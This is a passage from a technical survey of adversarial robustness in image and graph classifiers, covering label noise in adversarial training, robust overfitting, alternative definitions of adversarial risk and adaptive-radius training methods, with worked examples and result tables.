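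Text models with ordinary training also sometimes give the old label after a small edit changes the correct one, as the undefended digit classifier did. Tramèr and colleagues point to related work by Kaushik and colleagues (2019), who asked people to change a text as little as possible while changing its meaning, for example by turning a positive film review into a negative one. Classifiers trained on the original texts did poorly on the edited ones. Because a review has only two possible labels, a wrong answer on an edited review is the label that was correct before the edit.

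### Graphs with a computable answer

A graph neural network predicts a label for each node in a graph, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network, from the node's own data and its links to other nodes. An attacker can add or remove links. People can't act as the oracle here, because nobody can tell by looking at a large graph whether a node now belongs to another class.

Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, addressed this by generating artificial graphs from a known rule. Each node's data depend on its class, and nodes of the same class are more likely to be linked. Because they knew the rule, they could compute a node's most probable class for any set of links, and they used that class as the true label.

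Suppose nodes belong to one of two classes, A and B, and each link to a node counts as one unit of evidence for that node's class. A node with two links to class A, and one more unit from its own data, has 3 units in favour of A. If an attacker adds four links to class B, the balance shifts to 1 in favour of B. Gosch and colleagues would call a network that still predicts A over-robust, because its prediction stays the same after the true label has changed. For a node with 20 links to class A, the same four additions would not change the true label. A fixed limit on the number of changed links therefore has the same weakness as a single ε for every image.

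For most nodes, the commonly used limits allowed many graphs in which the label had changed. Every graph neural network that Gosch and colleagues tested was over-robust. Letting the networks use the known labels of the training nodes when making predictions reduced this over-robustness considerably, and also improved accuracy and resistance to ordinary attacks. The evidence is clearest for the artificial graphs, because the rule behind a real graph is unknown and any estimate of when a label changes depends on assumptions about it.

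## What happens when training keeps the old label on a changed image?

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original, so if a perturbation makes a horse look partly like a dog, the model still learns to answer "horse". *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that these copied labels act like labelling mistakes, and that this is why models become less robust when adversarial training goes on too long. Replacing the copied labels with less certain ones largely prevents the decline. The paper's explanation for the decline is less well supported, because nobody seems to have asked people what the perturbed training images show, and under two newer accounts the same benefit would appear even if every copied label were right.

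### A horse that looks partly like a dog

Bartoldson and colleagues perturbed a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse with the ten-step PGD attack they use in training, and the result could pass for a horse, a dog or something in between. They infer that training data, like benchmarks, can contain invalid images, and suggest removing them from both.

However, the horse comes from the test set, and they don't report how many training images change in this way. During training, the attack targets the current version of the model. Early versions have little robustness, so perturbations against them should mostly look like noise, and changes of meaning should become more common as the model becomes more robust.

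Their training also uses label smoothing of 0.1, which spreads a tenth of each label's weight evenly over the ten classes, so the horse's label is 91% "horse" and 1% each of the others. This label gives "ship" as much weight as "dog" and stays the same however much the attack changed the image.

### Label noise without a new class

Dong and colleagues treat the true label of an image as a probability distribution over the classes, which can be pictured as the share of people who would choose each class. Suppose 95% of people call the original image a horse and 5% call it a dog, and the perturbation changes these shares to 70% and 30%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, here (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25.

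Dong and colleagues define label noise as the share of training images whose assigned label differs from the true label, which is drawn at random from the image's label distribution. They assume that the original dataset has no such errors, so the copied labels still follow the original distributions even though perturbing the images has shifted the true ones. They prove that label noise is at least the average total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions, minus a small allowance for sampling.

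The simplest example has 1,000 identical images of a horse, which everyone agrees is a horse. A perturbation then reduces the probability of the label "horse" from 100% to 90%, with the other 10% spread over the remaining classes. If we drew a new label for each perturbed copy, about 100 would get a class other than "horse". Adversarial training still labels all 1,000 as horses, so about 100 labels count as wrong.

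Every image in this example is still most likely a horse, so none of them is an invariance adversarial example for a model that predicts "horse". This kind of label noise could therefore be common at radii well below the distance at which the label changes.

The comparison with 10% wrong labels gets the number right, but the effect on training may differ. Ordinary labelling mistakes contradict the labels of similar images, so a model has to memorise the exceptions. The 1,000 copied labels all agree, and a model can fit them by predicting "horse" too confidently. Contradictions would arise if attacks made horses look more like dogs and dogs more like horses, until similar-looking mixtures had different labels. Dong and colleagues suggest extending their example to images with similar features, but they don't measure how often such conflicts occur.

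### How much noise does the theory guarantee?

Their main theorem concerns an idealised attack, which knows the true label distribution and moves each image a distance ε in the direction that most reduces the probability of its label. With the notation simplified, the theorem is

noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · m/L − (ε²/4) · M − s

Here q is the data quality, meaning the average true probability of the assigned label before the attack. L is an upper limit on how quickly that probability can change, and m and M are its smallest and largest curvature within the ball. The allowance for sampling error, s, is about 0.006 for 50,000 images at 95% confidence.

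At small radii the first term dominates, so the guaranteed noise rises with ε. Better data reduces the guaranteed noise, since raising q from 95% to 99% cuts the first term to a fifth. But as ε increases, the second term grows with its square, so the guaranteed noise peaks at ε = (1 − q)m/(LM) and disappears by twice that radius. The actual noise may continue to rise, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. If q is 100%, as in the identical horses example, the theorem doesn't guarantee any noise at any radius.

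The curvature assumption is a bigger problem. Dong and colleagues require the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) to be positive, so the probability of the label must curve upward in every direction. But their proof also uses a point where this probability reaches its maximum of 1, and a function can't curve upward at a smooth maximum. Taking m to be the smallest absolute curvature removes the contradiction, but then the probability can't be flat in any direction. Many changes to a photograph, such as a slightly different shade in one corner of the background, should hardly affect what people see, so both m and the guaranteed noise would be close to zero.

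Even without this assumption, if an attack moves an image in a direction that makes its label less likely, a small enough step will lower the label's probability. Only experiments can establish whether the effect is large enough to matter.

### Robust overfitting and double descent

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that, after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering a model's robust loss on the training images but raises it on test images. This is called robust overfitting, and it surprised researchers because ordinary deep networks usually overfit much less. Stopping training early reduced the robust test error of one CIFAR-10 model from 31.1% to 28.4%.

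Label noise can cause a similar decline in ordinary training. A network first learns patterns that fit most of the labels, then memorises the wrong labels. If training continues long enough, the test error may fall a second time, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent (an epoch is one pass through the training set). In ordinary training, this second fall often requires a lot of label noise.

Researchers had thought robust overfitting was a separate phenomenon, partly because they hadn't seen the second fall in test error. Dong and colleagues trained for much longer at a fixed learning rate, and a large network's robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error fell and then rose, and a small network's error only fell. Dong and colleagues point out that ordinary training shows the same dependence on network size. This similarity supports their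 explanation but doesn't rule out another cause.

### Overfitting on images that never change

Adversarial training computes new perturbations as the model changes, which could cause overfitting. To remove this factor, Dong and colleagues used a robust model to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once and kept the original labels. They then used standard training to fit a new network to this fixed set. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbations were relatively large, for example at 16/255, and also showed double descent. A network trained on the unperturbed images did not overfit.

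As a control, they instead added Gaussian noise, which they assumed would not change the true label distribution. The network did not overfit, even at a noise strength of 80/255.

That assumption is doubtful. If 80/255 is the standard deviation, the noise has an ℓ2 size of about 17 on a CIFAR-10 image. In Borji's small pilot, people recognised only 5% of images with random noise of size 16. Noise this strong should make the labels very uncertain and, under Dong and colleagues' theory, produce a lot of label noise. The absence of overfitting suggests that uncertainty alone isn't enough to cause overfitting, and that adversarial perturbations may matter because they add patterns from other classes.

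Two further experiments used adversarial training itself. In the first, overfitting became stronger as the radius grew, as the theory predicts. In the second, Dong and colleagues trained only on high-quality images, with a radius of 8/255, and overfitting became weaker. They had no human ratings of quality, so they used the average confidence of ten adversarially trained networks in each image's label. This measure also favors images that are easy for such networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clear labels from the effect of easy images.

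### Giving attacked images softer labels

If copied labels cause the problem, better labels should reduce it. Dong and colleagues first adversarially train one model, then use its predictions to label attacked images for a second. The new label is

λ · (first model's prediction) + (1 − λ) · (original label)

Suppose the first model gives an attacked image of a horse a 60% probability of "horse", 30% of "dog" and 10% of other classes. With λ = 0.8, the new label is 68% "horse", 24% "dog" and 8% other classes. A second setting, the temperature, makes the first model's predictions more or less confident before the mixing. The method chooses the values of λ and the temperature that best predict the labels of attacked validation images.

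The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a ResNet-18. "Peak" is the model's best point in training, and "final" is the end.

| Dataset | Copied labels, peak | Copied labels, final | New labels, peak | New labels, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

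The new labels almost eliminate the decline. The improvement over a model stopped at its peak is smaller, between 1.1 and 1.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images at the peak also rose, from 82.67% to 84.26%.

*Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-guided label refinement, which doesn't need a separate first model. The method averages the current model's predictions on the clean and attacked versions of each image, keeps a running average of the results during training, and mixes this with the original label. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 51.2% at the peak during training and from 40.2% to 50.2% at the end. Plain label smoothing, which spreads probability evenly across classes, reached 48.4% and 44.6%. Much of the final gain therefore seems to depend on which other classes receive the probability.

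Yu and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels randomised. A network trained on the ordinary hard labels eventually fitted nearly all of them, including the wrong ones, whereas the new method's training accuracy stayed below the share of untouched labels. This shows that the method resists label noise, but not that adversarial training creates that noise.

In a more recent variation, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) studies whether softening the labels of some classes more than others can make robustness more even across classes.

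All these accuracy figures are measured against the original labels of the attacked test images, even when the attack changed an image's meaning. Softer labels therefore improve the usual robustness score, but these results don't show whether they also make models better at detecting when an image's meaning has changed.

### Can a trained model stand in for people?

The relabelling method assumes that a robust model's predictions are close to the true label distribution. Dong and colleagues need the same assumption to extend their theorem to real attacks, which follow the gradients of a trained model. They prove that such a model approximates the true distribution if enough training images lie close together.

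CIFAR-10 images seem to be much too far apart for the proof to give a useful limit. The proof covers the training images with small balls, and with ten classes and 95% confidence, one of its error terms falls below 1 only if the balls contain more than about 18 images on average. A total variation distance can never exceed 1, so a limit above 1 is uninformative. At a radius of 8/255, most balls would contain a single image, judging by the gaps between images that Yang and colleagues measured. Larger balls would contain more images, but they would increase the proof's other error term.

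The method also risks being circular because the first model learned from the same copied labels that the method is meant to correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the first model's predictions may be inaccurate and that their adjustments improve the match for the dataset as a whole but not for each image. Yu and colleagues report a similar limitation.

Dong and colleagues tested their adjustments on images with roughly known label distributions, which they made by blending pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes. If a blend was 70% horse and 30% dog, they took its true label to be 70% "horse" and 30% "dog". The best settings were similar for most images, which supports using one pair of settings for a whole dataset. But the proportions of a blend are only a guess at how people would label it.

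The human evidence is limited. Bartoldson and colleagues had people label attacked test images, and they show one test image that became ambiguous under a training attack. We can only infer that perturbed training images often become ambiguous and that a model's uncertainty about them matches people's.

### Overfitting without wrong labels

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace robust overfitting to images that a network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random starts each, and tested each model at its peak performance. Under attack, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. They call these images unlearnable and argue that the network eventually memorises irrelevant details of them, which weakens its robustness on other images.

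They then shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained again. The robust test accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as before. Shuffling the same number of labels among images that all the models had classified correctly hurt it badly. The network therefore seems to have learned nothing useful from the correct labels of the unlearnable images. This fits the idea that they act as noise, but also suggests that correcting a label matters less than no longer forcing the network to fit it with confidence.

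The number of unlearnable images also depends on the radius:

| Bound | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable images | 38 | 642 | 2,518 | 5,217 | 7,865 |

Some of these images may have changed meaning, but that probably doesn't explain most of them. At 8/255, the number of unlearnable images fell from 8,979 for a small network to 1,559 for a large one. More robust networks tend to produce more recognisable perturbations, so if changes of meaning were the main cause, we might expect the larger networks to have more unlearnable images. The comparison isn't decisive, because larger networks can also memorise more of the training set.

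In Lee and Chung's mathematical model, every label is correct and no perturbation is large enough to erase the feature that determines an image's label. Robust overfitting still occurs, because the labels of some images depend on a feature that the network can't represent. So robust overfitting can happen without label noise, at least in theory.

Their account also explains why soft labels help. In adversarial distillation, a "student" network learns from the predictions of a robust "teacher", as in Dong and colleagues' similar method. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five versions of this technique. The students' final accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.68% when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images and 50.59% when it was uncertain about them, even though the uncertain teacher was less robust. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard,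 was also a poor teacher. A student trained on its predictions reached 44.39% robust accuracy, compared with 55.47% for a student of a much less robust network.

This counts against the label-noise account if more robust models better estimate the true label distribution. But robust accuracy doesn't measure how well a model's uncertainty matches people's, so the confident teachers may have been wrong about which images are ambiguous.

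*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) focuses on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. With a hard label, any probability given to "truck" increases the loss, so late in training the network can reduce its loss by relying less on wheels. It then loses information that would have helped it resist attacks on new images. A soft label that gives "truck" some probability makes this less likely.

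To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much the features a network uses to recognize one class overlap with those it uses for other classes. The overlap was greatest around the 108th epoch, when robust accuracy peaked, and had dropped considerably by the 200th. It hardly dropped when the network was trained with soft labels from a teacher. The evidence is mostly correlational, but the explanation applies even if everyone agrees that the attacked image shows a car. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other explanations, including limits on what networks can represent and the stability of training.

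The accounts of Dong, Lee and Wei and their colleagues all predict more overfitting at larger radii and a benefit from soft labels, so neither finding distinguishes between them. A more direct test would compare training on people's labels for the perturbed images with training on labels that are just as uncertain but favour the wrong alternatives. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained models on the full range of people's answers for ordinary images, including CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was at least as good as with a single label per image, and the images the models were uncertain about overlapped more with those people were uncertain about. Nobody seems to have tried this with adversarially perturbed images.

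## Can robustness be defined so that it never demands a wrong answer?

Robustness can in principle be defined so that it never demands a wrong answer, either by comparing the model's prediction with the true label of the perturbed input or by ignoring perturbations that change the true label. Several groups have proposed such definitions, but robustness is hard to compute under them because they require true labels for perturbed inputs, whereas the usual definition requires only the labels that come with the dataset.

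### Four animals on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. Its true label is "cat" if the number is above 0 and "dog" otherwise. The test set has four equally common inputs: dogs at −0.8 and −0.4, and cats at 0.4 and 3. An attacker can move any input by up to 1, which is enough to move every input except the cat at 3 across 0.

The table compares three classifiers. The first is perfect and switches from "dog" to "cat" at 0. The second always answers "cat". The third switches at 1, so it mislabels every cat between 0 and 1, including the one at 0.4. Each percentage is the risk, the share of test inputs that count as errors under a given rule.

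| Rule | Perfect | Always "cat" | Switches at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's own answer throughout the ball | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Keep the original true label throughout the ball (usual rule) | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Match the true label at every point in the ball | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Be right, and stay right while the true label is unchanged | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Keep the label up to the true boundary | 0% | 50% | 50% |
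| Follow the true label distribution | 0% | 75% | 75% |

The first rule needs no true labels at all, and a constant classifier satisfies it perfectly. Zhang and Sun reject it for this reason.

Under the usual rule, the perfect classifier does worst. No classifier can get below 25% error, because the balls around the dog at −0.4 and the cat at 0.4 overlap. The third classifier reaches that minimum by misclassifying an unperturbed input. It also still answers "dog" when the attacker moves the dog at −0.4 to 0.5, where the true label is "cat", and the usual rule counts this invariance error as correct.

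Larger balls make this worse, and at a radius of 4, no classifier beats one that always gives the same answer. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which the best classifier under the usual rule becomes constant as the ball grows to cover every possible input, while the best under the third rule is the true labelling.

### Matching the true label at every point

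Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted existing definitions by what they compare the prediction on the perturbed input with. It can be the model's original prediction, the original true label, or the true label of the perturbed input. They recommend the last, which they call error-region risk. With f for the classifier and O for the oracle, the last two differ by a single symbol:

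- usual risk = Pr[ some x′ in the ball has f(x′) ≠ O(x) ]
- error-region risk = Pr[ some x′ in the ball has f(x′) ≠ O(x′) ]

The second version counts both sensitivity and invariance errors, and a perfect classifier always has zero risk under it. For images, the definition would also need to exclude those that have no label.

Diochnos and colleagues use a simple task to show how much the two can differ. Each input is a string of random bits, and the label is "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits, but a classifier checks those 5 and 95 others. It answers "no" to practically every random string. To make it answer "yes", an attacker must turn every 0 among the 100 bits it checks into a 1, which takes about 50 changes on average. The classifier therefore looks very robust by the usual definition. But the attacker can change the true label to "yes" by setting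 the 5 bits that matter to 1, which takes 2.5 changes on average, and the classifier still answers "no".

An almost perfect classifier can still have a high error-region risk. Diochnos and colleagues prove that if inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to reach an error from half of all inputs. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 changes. The result holds for every classifier and every true rule, but it depends on the inputs being uniformly random, and photographs are not.

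### Why is the correct rule hard to learn?

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study the same definition under the name "exact in the ball". They point out that its obvious disadvantage is needing true labels outside the dataset to measure the risk. They also prove that ordinary training data may not contain enough information to make the risk small.

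Their simplest example again uses strings of bits. The label is either the first bit or the second, but these two bits are always equal in the data, so no number of examples can show which one is the label. If an attacker flips one of them, the two possible rules disagree, and any classifier must be wrong on the altered string under one of the rules. For at least one of the two rules, the classifier's error-region risk is therefore 50% or more, although its ordinary accuracy can still be 100%. The second bit plays the same role as an overly robust feature, since it predicts the label in the dataset without defining it.

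Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to every non-trivial set of possible rules. If the learner knows nothing about how the inputs are distributed, no algorithm can guarantee a low risk from a reasonable number of examples, even against an attacker who flips a single bit. ("Reasonable" means that the number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the string.)

Assumptions about the data can help. Rules that check whether certain bits are all 1 can feasibly be learned robustly when inputs are uniformly random or close to it, provided the number of flipped bits grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length. Beyond that, robust learning again takes too many examples. A learner with access to the true label of any string it chooses can learn these rules exactly. For images, this would mean having people label perturbed pictures during training.

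Suppose the label depends on whether a certain group of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit in the group changes the label, so under the usual definition even the perfect classifier has a risk of 100% at any radius of 1 or more.

### Ignoring perturbations that change the label

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) count an error only if the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged but changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong. They define the true label by a "base classifier", which for images is human vision. They add ordinary error to this adversarial risk because, by itself, it is 0% for all three classifiers in the example. The table gives the sum.

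They prove that any classifier minimising this sum, with any weight on the adversarial part, also has the lowest possible ordinary error, provided the base classifier does too, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Without the requirement that the true label stays the same, the proof works only when practically no input lies within ε of a label change. Three of the four animals violate that condition.

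The theorem allows accurate classifiers that aren't robust. A classifier that switches at 0.3 gets all four animals right, but an attacker can move the cat at 0.4 to 0.2, where it is still a cat but the classifier labels it "dog".

This definition leaves out invariance errors. The third classifier labels both dogs "dog" even after perturbations move them into the cat region, and its only counted error is the unperturbed cat at 0.4. With more than two classes, the definition also misses some predictions that match neither the original label nor the new one. If a perturbation turns a horse into a dog and the model predicts "ship", the error isn't counted because the true label changed. The definition doesn't save much labelling either, since someone still has to judge whether each perturbed image kept its label.

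### Letting the radius follow the boundary

A single radius can be too large for some inputs and too small for others. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) therefore proposes a separate radius for each input. It uses the largest ball around the input in which a reference classifier, one with the lowest possible ordinary error, always gives the same answer. Another classifier meets this definition at an input if it labels the input correctly and gives the same label throughout that ball.

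In the example, the balls have radii of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 3. The third classifier now fails on the cat at 3, because it answers "dog" at 0.5, inside that cat's ball. A fixed radius of 1 would not have revealed this. Invariance errors still don't count, because a classifier may keep its answer beyond the ball without penalty.

In practice, nobody knows where the reference classifier changes its answer. Chowdhury and Urner suggest measuring the distance from each training example to the nearest one with a different label, and using at most half that distance as the radius. Balls around examples with different labels then never overlap.

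They also prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier still eventually learns the correct labels when random points from these balls are added to its training data, if every input has a definite label. The 2021 proof guarantees a low error only with at least 3^d examples, where d is the number of dimensions. For MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, that is a 375-digit number. A nearest-neighbour classifier may need far fewer, but the theorem gives no practical guarantee for images. A published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), makes the same case for adaptive radii.

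A more serious problem is that people may not change their answer halfway between two examples. This doesn't show in the example above because the closest dog and cat are equally far from 0. If the cat at 0.4 were at 0.6 instead, the reference classifier would switch at 0.1, and the perfect classifier would fail on both dogs for answering "cat" at 0.05. On MNIST, half the average ℓ∞ distance to the nearest digit of another class is about 0.495, well above the 0.4 at which most hand-edited digits had already changed label. Using the full half-distance would therefore demand even more wrong answers than the usual bound of 0.3 does. A smaller fraction would be safer, but human labels are needed to determine how small.

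### Letting predictions change gradually

Pang and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, treat the true label as a probability distribution over classes. Standard adversarial training teaches the model to predict the original input's distribution throughout the ball, even where a perturbation has made people less sure of the label. Pang and colleagues instead propose SCORE (self-consistent robust error), which compares the model's prediction at each perturbed input with the true distribution at that same input. A model that reproduces the true distribution has zero risk. SCORE penalizes a model both for changing its prediction when the true distribution hasn't changed and for failing to change it when the distribution has.

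Their main theorem relates SCORE to the usual risk. If the same distance measures both (total variation distance, for example), then

|usual risk − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual risk + C

where C is the average over the inputs of the largest change in the true distribution within the ball. In the example, C is 75%. The third classifier has a usual risk of 25%, so its SCORE must be at least 50%, and it is in fact 75%. Reducing the usual risk helps at first, but once it falls below C, any further reduction raises the minimum possible SCORE.

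Pang and colleagues observed this in a small one-dimensional experiment where they knew the true distribution and C was about 0.12. For roughly the first 100 training steps, the usual risk and SCORE fell together. After the usual risk dropped below C, SCORE began to rise.

For real images, nobody knows the true distribution or C. Training on SCORE directly also requires knowing how the true distribution changes with each pixel, and Pang and colleagues' estimates of this were too noisy to use. They instead kept the usual training objective but replaced its loss with squared error, which their theory supports, and clipped the loss values at a fixed threshold. Together, the two changes raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 48.39% to 49.63%.

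Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely true class never changes inside the ball, which makes their test identical to the usual one. That test can't show whether the model made fewer invariance errors. Their proposal corrects excessive confidence near a class boundary, but in practice it doesn't deal with perturbations that cross one.

### Limiting movement in unsafe directions

Another approach still requires a constant label but replaces the ball with a shape that fits the task. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* calls a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For each unsafe direction, it divides the distance a perturbation moves the image in that direction by the distance at which the label changes. The largest of these ratios is the perturbation's score, called Projected Displacement.

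The exact score requires knowing where every class ends, so the practical version uses training images. For ImageNet, it selects 50 varied images from each of the other 999 classes. It treats the direction from the original image x to each selected image z as unsafe, and assumes that the label changes halfway. The score of a perturbation δ is then

max over z of 2 · ⟨δ, z − x⟩ / ‖z − x‖²

or 0 if that is negative. The brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two changes point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. For the cat at 0.4 in the example, moving left to 0 gives a score of 1, while moving right always scores 0. The permitted region therefore includes every cat to the right and no dogs, which no ball around 0.4 could do.

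The measure gives even large random noise a low score because such noise barely moves an image in any direction chosen in advance. On ImageNet, a selected image is typically at an ℓ2 distance of 130. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an ℓ2 size of about 116, but would score only about 0.02 at that distance. A change of the same size straight towards the selected image would score 1.8.

### How well does it separate safe from unsafe changes?

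The main test applied 150 corruptions to 5,000 ImageNet validation images. The corruptions were of 30 types, including noise, blur, compression, fog and partial occlusion, at five strengths each, and the researchers treated them all as safe. For unsafe changes, they used the full difference between two photographs of different classes, which turns one photograph into the other.

Many of the corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as a complete replacement of the photograph, so any ℓ∞ limit that excluded the replacements would also exclude those corruptions. Projected Displacement and DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgments of similarity, could both exclude the replacements and allow most corruptions. Projected Displacement doesn't need human judgments, and it is easier to use in attacks because its permitted region is convex and an attacker can efficiently move a perturbation back inside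 it.

Replacing a whole photograph is an easy case, however, because the measure is meant to detect movement towards images of other classes, and a replacement turns the image into one of them. Nobody labelled the corrupted images, and the researchers acknowledge that the strongest weather and digital corruptions remove most of the useful information.

The test also didn't include small changes that alter the label. A perturbation can score above 1 only if it is larger than half the distance to some selected image. The perturbation Tramèr and colleagues used to replace the goldfinch with a pineapple has an ℓ2 size of 19. If the nearest selected image is 130 away, that swap can score at most 0.29, so it would count as safe under this measure. The exact version would exclude the swap, but the practical version allows it because the training set has no pineapple on that background.

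The researchers also attacked six models from RobustBench at an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, then pulled each perturbation back within a Projected Displacement limit. Accuracy rose for every model, from 25% to 32% for the best and from 4% to 17% for the worst. They take this as a sign that the limit removed unsafe perturbations. But accuracy tends to rise whenever an attacker has fewer options, and no one checked what the removed perturbations looked like. The limit, as they describe it, was also 16/255, or about 0.06, far below the score of 1 at which, under the theory, labels should change. They note that an attack designed for the new limit would probably give lower, more accurate figures.

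### The case for the simple ball

The usual definition needs only the model, the original label and a radius. Anyone can test a model against it with existing attacks, and two papers that use the same dataset, norm and radius measure the same quantity. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) warns that the variety of definitions makes approaches hard to compare. The alternatives would make comparison harder if each paper chose its own human labellers, reference classifier or set of unsafe directions.

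A small enough radius also removes most of the disagreement. If the attacker can move the four animals by at most 0.3, none can cross 0. The usual rule, the error-region rule and the rule of Suggala and colleagues then give identical results: 0% for the perfect classifier, 50% for the constant one and 25% for the third. SCORE also gives these results because every label in the example is certain.

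The ball can be useful even when the agreement is incomplete. Chowdhury and Urner prove, for two classes, that if a share p of inputs lies within the radius of a label change, the classifier with the lowest usual risk has an ordinary error at most p above the minimum. But they also construct a case where a slightly too large radius makes the most robust and the most accurate classifiers disagree on half of all inputs. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses the error-region rule because many inputs in its learning problems lie near the boundary.

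For MNIST at 0.4, p is about 88%, so the usual definition is unsuitable. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that p is at least about 3%, but nobody has searched for label changes around the images that their model classified correctly. Such a search would need human labels for only a sample of images, once for each dataset and radius, whereas the error-region rule would need new labels for every model.

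## Which training methods try to avoid both kinds of error?

Researchers have tried giving each training image its own radius, changing the labels of strongly perturbed images, protecting parts of the picture from attack, and training on images whose meaning has changed. Many of these methods raise accuracy on clean images with little loss of robustness. Nearly all the papers tested only clean images and sensitivity attacks, so their results don't show whether the methods reduce invariance errors. A small study on handwritten digits tested both kinds of error and found that adversarial training lowered the network's agreement with people. Adding label-changing images to the training recovered more than half of that loss but made the network less robust to ordinary attacks.

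### A separate radius for each image

The label-changing distance varies from image to image, and Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, therefore vary the training radius too. Ideally, they would give each image the largest ball that contains no image of another class. They don't know how large that is, so they estimate it from the model's mistakes:

1. Train at one fixed radius for a few epochs (usually ten on CIFAR-10). Without this step, the untrained model's random answers would quickly shrink every radius.
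2. Attack each image with PGD at slightly more than its stored radius. If the model still gives the right label, choose the larger radius.
3. If the model fails, try the stored radius, and choose that if the model withstands it. Otherwise choose a slightly smaller one.
4. Store a weighted average of the old radius and the chosen one, and train on an image perturbed by that amount, with the old label. If the model gets the clean image wrong, train on the clean image instead.

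For example, suppose an image has a stored radius of 8/255 and the step is 2/255. If the model withstands an attack at 10/255 and the two radii have equal weight, the new radius is their average, 9/255.

On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where the comparison model was trained with a fixed radius of 16/255. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 when the attacker aims for a randomly chosen wrong class.

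| Attack bound | None | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Separate radii | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Some of the loss at 16/255 could come from images that really had changed class, but nobody labelled the attacked images. Balaji and colleagues did look at the CIFAR images that received small radii. Many were ambiguous, and a perturbation of 16/255 visibly changed their class, while images with large radii hardly changed.

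The method's weakness is that it sets each radius using the model's own predictions. If faint noise changes the prediction, the radius shrinks even though the true label hasn't changed. If the meaning changes but the prediction doesn't, the attack fails and the radius grows. For a classifier that always outputs "3", every radius around a 3 would keep growing. The method therefore can't correct a model that is already too invariant.

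*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) is based on the margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model. For each correctly classified image, the method runs PGD and then scales the resulting perturbation until it just reaches the model's decision boundary. If the scaled perturbation is smaller than a chosen maximum, the method trains on the perturbed image with its original label, which pushes the boundary further away. It also trains on the clean images.

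They prove that reducing the loss at the smallest successful perturbation increases the margin. Training at a fixed radius larger than the margin has no such guarantee, and it can fail completely, as the CIFAR-10 results show:

| Training | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed radius of 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
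| Fixed radius of 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Max-margin, up to 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

Max-margin training is much less sensitive to the choice of radius, but it measures the margin as the distance to the model's boundary, not to the point where people change their answer. If an image's meaning changes at 10/255, the training objective still rewards pushing the boundary out to 32/255. The method might therefore produce more invariance errors than training at 8/255, but Ding and colleagues didn't test for them.

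### Holding the boundary back

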